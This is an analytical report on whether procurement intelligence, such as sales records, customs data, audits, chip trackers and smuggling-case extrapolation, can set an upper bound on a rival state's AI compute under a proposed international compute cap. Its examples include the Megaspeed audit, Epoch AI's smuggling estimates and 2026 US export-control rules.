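# Can procurement intelligence bound a rival state's total AI compute?

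## What a compute cap would require a verifier to know

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C that are built for the arithmetic of AI models. A compute cap is an agreed limit on compute. Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements around such a limit, mostly out of fear that unrestrained AI development could end in catastrophe. A state that signed one would want to know whether its rival was complying. One way to find out is procurement intelligence, which is information about what a state buys, how much and through whom. Governments and outside researchers piece it together from sales records, customs data, court cases, informants and intercepts.

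No compute cap is in force. At their Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, Associated Press). After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither report mentions a limit on chips or training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), offers an early outline of US legislation with speed limits on AI development. He also wants Washington to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls.

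### Why anyone can count chips

Accelerators are easier to count than most things a state might hide, because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips need. ASML alone builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A frontier chip passes through several of these companies, which keep business records. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures the paper uses, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. However, China is building its own supply chain, and its factories have no obligation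 to show their accounts to a foreign verifier.

A country's stock includes many chip models, so analysts convert it into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing speed. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines one H100e as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. It also states this in total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules, which multiplies speed by the bit length of the numbers. One H100e is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP.

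The H100e unit leaves out memory and the links between chips, which determine how well thousands of them can work on one task. A chip with slow arithmetic and ample memory counts for little in H100e even if it runs trained models well. Scher and colleagues judge that memory matters less than speed, but their treaty text still regulates any cluster (a group of accelerators networked to work together) that exceeds either the speed of 16 H100s or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. The unit also measures peak speed, which real workloads never reach. Using peak speed overstates what a stock of chips can do, which is harmless for a verifier who wants a ceiling, but leaving out memory can understate it.

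### The accounting identity

Whatever a state holds, it got from somewhere. Its stock at any date therefore satisfies a simple identity:

**stock = legal imports + diverted imports + domestic production + chips made abroad through front companies − retired chips**

Diverted imports are chips sold legally and then moved by someone else to a buyer or country that export rules forbid. Front-company chips are those that a designer, unable to order openly from a foreign foundry, orders through a firm that hides the connection, so they never show up as finished products sold to the rival. Retired chips are those that have failed or been scrapped.

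The identity is true by definition, but it is useful because each term requires different evidence and is prone to different errors. Sellers record legal imports, while diverters and front companies try to hide theirs. The terms are also cumulative, so if analysts miss 50,000 chips in one year, their total stays 50,000 too low until those chips wear out.

The identity does not count rented compute. A Chinese company can train a model in a Malaysian data centre on accelerators that it neither owns nor has imported. In November 2026 the US export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued a rule against this practice. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop remote arrangements in third countries from circumventing the restrictions on sensitive technology. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre that provides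 Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12,000,000 TPP (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026). That threshold is about 760 H100e.

Whether a cap counts rented chips could matter a great deal. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. In its scenarios, strict enforcement against remote access and smuggling, combined with ending licences for Nvidia's H200 chip, would widen the American lead in 2027 from six times to twelve. If the American stock is the same in both cases, Chinese firms lose half of the compute they could otherwise use. The scenarios bundle the three measures, so the effect of renting alone is unclear. But an agreement that ignored rented chips could leave a large gap, and one that included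 them would require the verifier to know the customers of cloud companies around the world. It would also need a rule against double counting, since one chip can serve two countries in the same week. Counting chips by location, and listing rented capacity separately, is probably the cleanest choice.

### Three things a cap can limit

A cap can apply to a state's total stock of accelerators, the size of any one cluster, or the computation used in a single training run. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them, and four name thresholds. The four are the treaty by Scher and colleagues and three proposals from 2025: *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The H100e figures in brackets are conversions at peak speed.

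| Proposal | Training run: banned above | Training run: licence or monitoring above | Speed: banned above | Speed: licence or monitoring above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ operations | – | – | – |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ operations | 10²² operations | – | 16 H100e |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10¹⁹ per second (10,000 H100e) | 10¹⁷ per second (100 H100e) |
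| Aguirre | 10²⁷ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁰ per second (100,000 H100e) | 10¹⁸ per second (1,000 H100e) |

None of these numbers limits a state's total stock. The nearest thing is a cap on chip production, which Al Ramiah et al. and Scher et al. both include. To enforce a pure limit on cluster size, a verifier doesn't need to know the total, at least in principle. It has to search for large installations and can ignore chips scattered in small lots. Under a limit on total stock, a thousand chips in a thousand basements count as much as a thousand in one hall, so the verifier has to account for scattered chips too.

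Limits on training runs fall between the two. The computation in a run is the number of chips, times their peak speed, times the share of that peak they achieve, times the duration. At 40 per cent of peak, 1,000 H100s reach 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and 16 H100s need five years. Scher and colleagues leave clusters of up to 16 H100e alone because a forbidden run on one would be too slow. Sixty such clusters, though, would need only about a month if their owner could make them train as one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheats to try this kind of distributed training, and they think a verifier may have to monitor even fairly small data centres. Under their remedy, "compute accounting", each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, inspectors check the register, and the operator then shows that too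 few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation. Across a whole country that argument works only if someone can also say how many chips are in no register, so once distributed training is practical, a limit on training runs also requires knowing the total.

How precisely a verifier must know the total depends heavily on the threshold. A violator with 100,000 hidden H100e would need almost ten months to exceed a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but 1,000 would be enough for one run a month above a limit of 10²⁴.

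The thresholds are also likely to fall. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year, and they conclude that the cluster size worth monitoring shrinks at the same pace. The higher limits already look loose. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, so a ban at 10²⁷ would not have stopped them. The pseudonymous forum writer backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure really bad news for most agreements that depend on verifying compute, though a reply pointed out that the largest models may have used more. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist,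 Jakub Pachocki, are discussing limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a newly trained model predicts text. Companies that report their loss honestly could pace themselves that way, but such limits do little about a state that trains in secret, because a verifier would still have to find its chips.

### Why a best estimate is not enough

Suppose an agreement caps each side's stock at one million H100e, and analysts estimate the rival's stock at 800,000, with a range of 500,000 to 1.4 million. The best estimate is under the cap, but the rival could be 400,000 over it without contradicting anything the analysts know. They therefore can't certify compliance, which requires an upper bound (a figure that the true total is below with a stated confidence) that is under the cap. They also can't prove a violation, which requires a lower bound above the cap.

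Procurement intelligence is better at setting lower bounds than upper bounds, because each confirmed purchase raises the lower bound, while an upper bound also has to account for purchases that nobody saw. The upper bound on total compute is harder still because it combines bounds on several terms of the identity. A cautious analyst can set retired chips at zero, which leaves four terms to bound. If each of the four upper bounds holds with 95 per cent confidence, the chance that all four hold may be as low as 80 per cent. To guarantee 95 per cent confidence in the sum, each bound has to hold with almost 99 per cent confidence. This method is pessimistic when errors in different terms are independent and tend to cancel. I would be slow to assume that they do in a treaty setting, because a government that decides to cheat can increase several terms at once.

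Koopmanschap and Barten sketch another way to set a ceiling, which is to start from world production and subtract every chip with a known owner. Of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's data, 4.5 million have no traced corporate owner. They expect further work to trace most of these, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for", which they treat as a rough bound on the largest cluster that anyone could be hiding. The subtraction is sound, but the reduction from 4.5 million to one million is a guess about what further tracing would find, and the starting figure has to include every factory's output. A treaty that relied on this ceiling would need evidence for both.

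### Completeness and correctness

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is complete and whether it is correct, and both checks can apply to chips. A declaration is complete if it lists every chip the state holds, and correct if the state uses the listed chips as it says it does. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks. The first, keeping monitored chips from forbidden work, concerns correctness. The other two, steering newly made chips into monitored facilities and finding existing chips that are hidden, are needed for completeness.

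Cameras, workload logs and inspectors can do a lot to verify that a declaration is correct, but they don't help with a warehouse that nobody declared. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, observes that a party can get around essentially any restriction on the inputs to AI research by doing the prohibited work on compute that nobody effectively monitors. Procurement intelligence is useful almost entirely for detecting undeclared compute. A verifier compares the declared stock with an independent count, and a higher count suggests covert compute, meaning accelerators that a party holds but has not declared.

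A verifier's task is hardest on the day an agreement begins. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if controls on new chips work, the search for hidden chips is necessary only at entry, because no more can be diverted to unmonitored channels afterwards. But by that day the state has spent years buying and building its stock without having promised anyone an account of it. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not only from their share of the world's stock, so it remains even when new production far exceeds the hidden stock. This is true for a limit on training runs, because 1,000 H100e would still reach 10²⁴ operations in a month however many chips the rest of the world had added.

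### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what outsiders know about China's stock comes from four years of US efforts to limit it. Export controls produce licence applications, compliance files, investigations and prosecutions, and they give journalists and researchers a reason to look, but they also give buyers a reason to hide their purchases. Washington has intermittently expanded its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022, as Morrison Foerster recounts. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026. In the same action, it introduced the limits on remote access and added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk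 of diversion. China may still buy chips up to Nvidia's H200 under licence, but Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders", AsiaOne reported, as Chinese firms try to build up their own supply. If that continues, legal imports, the best-documented term in the identity, will make up a smaller share of what China adds each year, and the total will depend more on smuggling and domestic production.

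## Sales records, trade statistics and audits

A legal chip sale leaves records at each stage. The chip designer books the revenue, a server maker takes delivery, customs officers in both countries log any shipment across a border, and a large buyer usually tells its investors what it has spent. Outsiders can use these records to work out who owns most of the world's accelerators. They have more trouble when a distributor sells the hardware to a small private company that publishes nothing.

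### Who owns the world's chips

The most detailed public count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which gives a world total of 20.2 million units at the end of 2025, 15.7 million of them with a known owner. Koopmanschap and Barten split the remaining 4.5 million into 1.12 million belonging to customers in China and 3.36 million belonging to everyone else. Epoch AI also found that five companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle) control about two-thirds of the world's compute.

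Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are almost certainly H100e. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of smuggling, puts 660,000 H100e at roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, which implies a stock of about 22 million H100e. It also puts 300,000 H100e at about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home, which implies about 1.2 million. Both results match the ownership figures, which would be an odd coincidence if those figures counted physical chips. The difference is large for anyone searching buildings, because Nvidia's recent chips count for more than two H100e each, so 4.5 million H100e could be as few as two million chips.

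Epoch's H100e also differs slightly from the unit in the treaty by Scher and colleagues, because Epoch compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic and the treaty uses 16-bit. The two units agree for any chip that, like the H100, runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. They differ for other chips, so negotiators would have to settle on one definition before either side started counting.

Epoch AI estimates how many chips Nvidia and the other vendors sold from their revenue and estimated average prices, then divides the chips among buyers. For Nvidia, which made most of the chips, it relies mainly on the company's statement that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia, and checks the result against what Microsoft and Meta report spending on equipment.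 Big buyers get a discount of perhaps 5 to 10 per cent, so Epoch raises their chip counts by 3 to 6 per cent. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies, and all of Huawei's to China.

The estimate can be very precise when a chip owner publishes enough data. CoreWeave, the largest of the "neoclouds" (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips), disclosed that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of power capacity at the end of 2024. For 2025 it disclosed only its power capacity, which rose to 850 megawatts. Epoch divided the added power by the amount each chip model uses, including its share of the server's power, which is about 1.5 kilowatts for an H100 and 2.1 for a B200. After adding chips that CoreWeave had probably bought but not yet installed, Epoch estimated 852,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 811,000 to 866,000. To check this, Epoch calculated that the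 installed chips should have earned about $4.9 billion in 2025, and CoreWeave reported $5.1 billion.

Data on the 3.36 million H100e in the "Other" group are far less precise. Dozens of smaller neoclouds may own most of this compute. Some belongs to "sovereign AI" projects, a loose marketing term for national computing programmes outside the United States. These projects supplied 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Tesla has reported 120,000 H100e. Epoch has no full breakdown of the rest.

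Diverted chips are mostly in the Other group too. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, so a chip later diverted illegally to China is already in the world total, under the wrong owner. Epoch assumes that none of these chips came out of sales credited to the five giants, xAI or CoreWeave. If so, at most 3.36 million H100e of diverted Nvidia chips had reached China, and China's total could not exceed about 4.5 million. The true figure is surely far lower, because real cloud companies own most of the group's chips. But an analyst can lower the ceiling only by confirming the holdings of small private firms one at a time.

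Even this loose ceiling is uncertain, because it is the difference between two large estimates. If Epoch has overestimated the named companies' compute by 5 per cent, almost 800,000 H100e belong in the Other group instead, which is more than Epoch's median estimate of all the compute smuggled to China.

Nvidia itself doesn't always know where its chips end up. About a fifth of its revenue comes from customers based in Taiwan, many of them presumably server makers. Nvidia estimates that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from these customers was for end users in the United States and Europe. According to its annual report, it bases such estimates on purchase orders, product specifications and internal sales data. Chips can be installed weeks or months after Nvidia books the sale, and at the end of 2025 the company held $21 billion of inventory that the ownership figures leave out. Because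 Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024, a count that stops in December 2025 may already miss a large part of the world's stock.

### Legal sales to China

Nvidia's legal sales to China are unusually easy to count because export controls led the company to design separate models for that market. Nearly all revenue from those models comes from China. Epoch's median estimate is that Chinese customers have officially bought a total of 400,000 H100e of compute from Nvidia since 2022.

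More than half of that came from one model, the H20, which Nvidia introduced in 2024. Before the US began requiring a licence for it in April 2025, China had imported almost $18 billion worth, or around 220,000 H100e. An H20 has only about 15 per cent of an H100's computing speed, so the shipments contained nearly 1.5 million chips, at about $12,000 each. The count depends on that price, so if the true average was 10 per cent lower, China received about 24,000 more H100e than Epoch estimates. The H100e figure also doesn't account for the H20's memory, which is larger than an H100's.

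Earlier sales are harder to estimate. Nvidia never published separate revenue for the A800 and H800, the models it designed for China before the H20, so Epoch infers how many were sold from total Chinese purchases at the time. Epoch thinks Chinese customers bought between 10 and 20 per cent of all A100s, which Nvidia could sell freely until October 2022. AMD's contribution is small. The company disclosed $390 million of sales of its China model in 2025, or about 32,500 chips at the price Epoch assumes.

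The US lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. In December the US government allowed sales of the H200, which matches the H100 in speed and has more memory. According to Epoch, no H200s had shipped under the new licences by the end of Nvidia's financial quarter in January 2026. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November. Measured by speed, that is less than a fifth of what the H20s supplied. Nvidia also sells the H200 in other countries, so its H200 revenue does not isolate sales to China as its H20 revenue did. US officials can presumably track these shipments through the licences, but outsiders have less information than they had about the H20.

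### Comparing two countries' customs records

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on the seller. A shipment between two countries should appear in both the exporter's and the importer's records. In a method called mirror statistics, an analyst compares the value that one country reported sending, for a given customs category and period, with the value that the other reported receiving. The analyst adjusts for freight and insurance, which importers usually include in the value and exporters leave out. If the importer still recorded much more than the exporter, some goods may have left under a false description or destination.

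Suppose, as an illustration, that China recorded $3 billion of server imports from Malaysia in a year, while Malaysia recorded $1 billion of server exports to China. Freight and insurance are too small a part of a server's price to explain a threefold difference. If the $2 billion difference were all spent on AI accelerators at $30,000 to $40,000 each, it would buy between 50,000 and 67,000 of them.

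Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese customs records because selling them is legal inside China, as Epoch points out in its smuggling study. A smuggler has to deceive officials in the exporting country, who may be enforcing American rules or cooperating with Washington, but the importer has little reason to lie to Chinese customs. Under a compute cap, a government hiding chips from a verifier would have a reason to alter its import figures or stop publishing them. If it did, the method would fail.

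Such a gap could also have innocent causes. Customs offices generally credit imports to the country where the goods were made and exports to the last destination the exporter knows of. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it to China through a dealer in Singapore, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore. Both records would be truthful, and the server may contain no restricted chip. Malaysia makes servers in bulk. TrendForce (2025), citing Taiwan's *Economic Daily News*, reports that Super Micro's new capacity in the state of Johor can produce up to 5,000 server racks a month, and that another manufacturer, Wiwynn, has mass-produced racks there since 2023. Chinese importers also sometimes overstate prices to move money out of the country despite its capital controls. Customs categories are also too coarse to separate an AI server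 from an ordinary computer.

Malaysia's imports are just as ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. Some of these systems may have gone on to China. But Microsoft was about to open three data centres in Malaysia, Alibaba Cloud was opening its third, and buyers were hurrying to import hardware before the AI Diffusion Rule took effect.

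A gap between two countries' trade records can give investigators a good reason to look for particular shipments, but it can't serve as an upper or lower bound on smuggling. Innocent trade could account for much of the gap, and smuggled goods don't add to it if the smuggler gives both customs offices the same false description or sends the goods through a different country.

### The Megaspeed audit

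An audit should settle what trade statistics can't, because auditors count the hardware. The best-known attempt concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that rents Nvidia chips in South-East Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Grunewald summarises, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the chips, but could not find the other 50,000.

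Nvidia later announced that it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its co-founder Jensen Huang has said that the company "counted every one". But Nvidia has not published how many it found on the later visits. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays further Bloomberg findings that make these assurances harder to accept. Nvidia had told Washington that it visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on this.

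Nvidia had also given US officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners sold to Megaspeed, and that count was 50,000 too low. It is unclear whether these are the same 50,000 that the audit missed. If they are, Nvidia may have been checking the warehouses against an incomplete list. In mid-November 2025 it told Bloomberg that its inventory checks had found everything where it should be, and it could have said so in good faith if it expected 86,000 chips and found 86,000. Journalists had a more accurate figure than Nvidia in this case, which shows why an audit needs an independent count of the chips that should be there.

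Some of the missing chips may still have been in boxes. According to Malaysian customs data that Stanciuc cites, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s, a recent Nvidia model, in November 2025. If auditors overlooked those, they would make up about a third of the gap. The imports are puzzling, however, because Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Nvidia also says the Commerce Department has since let it send parts and replacement components, but a shipment of 17,544 chips worth $787 million seems too large to be spare parts. Megaspeed could have bought the chips from an intermediary, in which case Nvidia's own records might not show the sale.

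Government investigators have had broader powers than Nvidia's auditors, but they have not publicly accounted for the chips either. The Department of Justice (2026) gave the official chronology in a joint statement with the Commerce Department. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales in May 2025. In June, Commerce agents inspected Megaspeed on site with Singaporean officers and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, which was still open 17 months after the inspection.

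In February 2025, Singapore began its own inquiry into suspected false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. According to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026), police concluded a year later that they had too little evidence that Megaspeed's then chief executive had committed an offence. But they found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role in the company, and they barred her from returning to Singapore.

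US officials suspect that some of the chips ended up in China, Grunewald reports, but Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling. The company has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). By 23 November 2026, without waiting for the result, the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which bars it from buying American semiconductors, according to Revell's *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal* (2026).

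This dispute has a large effect on estimates for the whole of China. Most of the missing chips seem to be of Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation, so Epoch converts the 50,000 chips to about 111,000 H100e. All the diversion cases in its database add up to about 282,000 H100e, and Megaspeed accounts for two-fifths of that. If Nvidia did find the chips, the total falls to about 171,000. If they went to China, they gave it nearly three times as much compute as all the H200s in Grunewald's estimate, and added about a tenth to what it had bought legally or made itself by the end of 2025. Running at 40 per cent of peak speed, they could also complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about nine months. In Epoch's model, the number of chips Megaspeed diverted can be as low as zero. But the model also scales up the known cases to allow for undetected ones, so uncertainty about these 50,000 chips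 makes the overall estimate uncertain by several times that number.

### Trackers and location checks

Audits come after the fact, but US authorities have also tried to track shipments in transit. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) summarises a Reuters report that officials hid location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers, usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. Some trackers were as large as a smartphone, and at least one operation dates from 2024. Officials wanted to build cases against people suspected of breaking export rules.

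A tracker of this kind can provide strong evidence about one shipment but little about how common diversion is, because officials chose shipments they already had reason to watch. A random sample would be far more informative. If officials tracked 300 randomly chosen shipments and none were diverted, they could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all such shipments are. This is the kind of upper bound a verifier needs, though it would hold only for shipments of similar size, and only if smugglers did not find and remove the trackers.

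Nvidia has begun to use software to check where its chips are. On 30 November 2026 it announced that neoclouds outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence tool, to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Joining the monitoring programme is also a condition of official partner status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The tool combines server data with the time that messages take to travel. Signals cover about 200 kilometres of optical fibre per millisecond, so a chip that answers a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, round trip, must be less than 1,000 kilometres away and can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can only delay the answer, so a distant chip can't pass for a near one as long as the answer has to come from the chip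 itself.

Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Even if all were Nvidia's fastest, 100,000 chips would provide only a little over 1 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The new requirement should raise that share, and it applies to the small cloud companies whose chips are hardest to count from sales records. But when a chip stops reporting, Nvidia cannot tell whether it has been smuggled, unplugged or broken. Owners of chips that reached China before the requirement have no reason to start reporting them, and the system has never covered Huawei's chips.

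## Extrapolating from known smuggling cases

Sales records list a smuggled chip under the wrong owner, and location software misses a chip that never reports. To estimate how many accelerators have reached China illegally, analysts therefore start with the cases that prosecutors and journalists have exposed, and scale them up. The basic calculation is:

**smuggled total = alleged chips × share of the allegations that is true ÷ detection rate**

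The detection rate is the share of all diverted chips that comes to light. Indictments and news reports give the number of chips allegedly diverted, and a careful reader can judge how reliable those sources are. But the detection rate also depends on undetected cases.

Epoch AI published the most detailed estimate of this kind in April 2026. Its median is 660,000 H100e smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's compute. The group combined a calculation based on chips leaving the legal supply chain with one based on chips for sale inside China.

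### The known cases

The first calculation uses a database of twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for nine-tenths of the computing power: a scheme involving Super Micro servers (141,000 H100e) and the missing Megaspeed chips (111,000 H100e). Aperia, a Singapore cloud company whose chief executive has pleaded not guilty, accounts for another 10,000 H100e. The other nine cases range from 5,600 chips to six, which a college student handled.

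The Super Micro case became public in March 2026, when US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the company and two other men. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a firm in South-East Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. A logistics company then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. To fool auditors, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a Commerce Department inspection, a surveillance camera allegedly filmed one of them using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. No court has yet tested these allegations.

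The firm bought $2.5 billion worth of servers, but prosecutors put a figure on only part of what reached China, at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of April and May 2025. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, that $510 million is about 29,000 H100e. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers went to China, so the model's range for the diverted amount runs from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it. Thailand's limited data-centre capacity is a reason to think the larger amounts are closer to the truth. The buyer was reportedly a Bangkok firm called OBON. All of Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Grunewald points out that OBON's servers would have needed more than 100.

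Prosecutors gave a value in dollars, so Epoch AI also had to guess how many chips the money bought, and which ones. It assumed 80,000 chips at about $31,000 each, half of them B200s, which count for about 2.5 H100e each. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* confirms that the $510 million batch included both B200s and the slower H200s, but doesn't give the proportions. The total would be 80,000 H100e if all 80,000 chips were H200s and 200,000 if all were B200s, though the same money would buy fewer B200s. The assumed mix therefore affects the estimate about as much as the assumed number of servers that got through.

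The only plea deal that Epoch AI cites, in the Hao Global case, covers 1,776 H100s, less than 1 per cent of the 282,000 total. A verifier who wanted a lower bound that no one could dispute would therefore have almost no admissions to base it on.

### The detection rate

Epoch AI assumes that about 80 per cent of what the reports allege is accurate, with a 90 per cent interval of 61 to 94 per cent. This reduces 282,000 H100e to about 226,000. It then divides this figure by a detection rate with a median of about 25 per cent. The main text gives the rate's range as 10 to 80 per cent, but a footnote gives it as 10 to 60. The footnote's median of 24.5 per cent is the geometric mean of 10 and 60, as it would be for a lognormal distribution with that range. Other parts of the model use lognormal distributions, so the simulation probably used the footnote's range.

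The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. If investigators have found 80 per cent of diverted chips, the 226,000 H100e imply a total of 282,000. At 60 per cent the total is 376,000, at 25 per cent it is 902,000, and at 10 per cent it is 2.26 million.

Epoch AI's median from this part of the model is 530,000, with an interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. It is well below 902,000 because the model includes uncertainty about the two largest cases. Between half and all of the Super Micro servers may have reached China, and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. At the midpoint of both ranges, the alleged total falls from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 then gives about 610,000. Doubts about the smaller cases and skewed distributions probably explain the rest of the difference.

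The 25 per cent figure is based on an analogy with other crimes. Research suggests that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because they involve financial fraud. It also argues that detecting a smuggler is easier than intercepting a shipment, since catching a repeat offender exposes earlier deals. That is a good reason to expect a higher detection rate than customs officers achieve against drugs, but it doesn't establish how much higher. Tax authorities can estimate their detection rate by auditing taxpayers at random and comparing the results with what ordinary enforcement caught, but nobody has published a random audit of chip buyers.

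The US government may have a better idea of the rate than outsiders do. Epoch AI notes that it had stopped Super Micro's shipments to the South-East Asian buyer long before the indictment made the allegations public, and other investigations may still be secret. On the other hand, a government can search the offices of tax evaders and fraudulent companies. A state that covertly bought chips in breach of a compute cap would protect the smugglers, so a verifier could expect to detect fewer of them.

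Ownership data from sales records limit how low the detection rate can be. At most 3.36 million H100e of Nvidia's chips have owners obscure enough for diversion to be possible. If 226,000 H100e of the alleged smuggling is real, investigators have found at least 7 per cent of what smugglers moved. If auditors could confirm that legitimate cloud companies own two-thirds of those 3.36 million, 1.1 million would remain. The detection rate would then have to be at least 20 per cent, and smuggling could not have reached the 1.6 million at the top of Epoch AI's interval. Auditing legitimate companies may therefore lower the upper bound more than catching another smuggler would, provided the original sales figures are accurate.

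### The market inside China

The second calculation starts instead with dealers in China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and reporters can call them. In July 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces and spoke to 25 of them. A month later the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

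Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it uses ranges of 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model combines the ranges. The model includes some variation in sales that affects the whole market and some that affects each dealer separately. If each dealer's sales varied independently, high and low sales would cancel out and the range for the total would be far too narrow. Applying a single uncertain average to every dealer would make the range unrealistically wide.

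Fewer reporters counted dealers in 2025, so the model uses a wider range for the number of dealers that year, 20 to 200. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the American ban on the H20 led Chinese buyers to turn to the grey market. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion worth of chips entered China in those months, and that one dealer, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million worth.

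Some Chinese companies import smuggled chips without a dealer. Epoch AI assumes that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the total (interval 57 to 96 per cent) and scales up accordingly, partly because all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. But a company that arranges its own imports doesn't need to look for customers, so it is less likely to attract a reporter's attention. The known cases would probably involve middlemen even if a large share of the trade did not.

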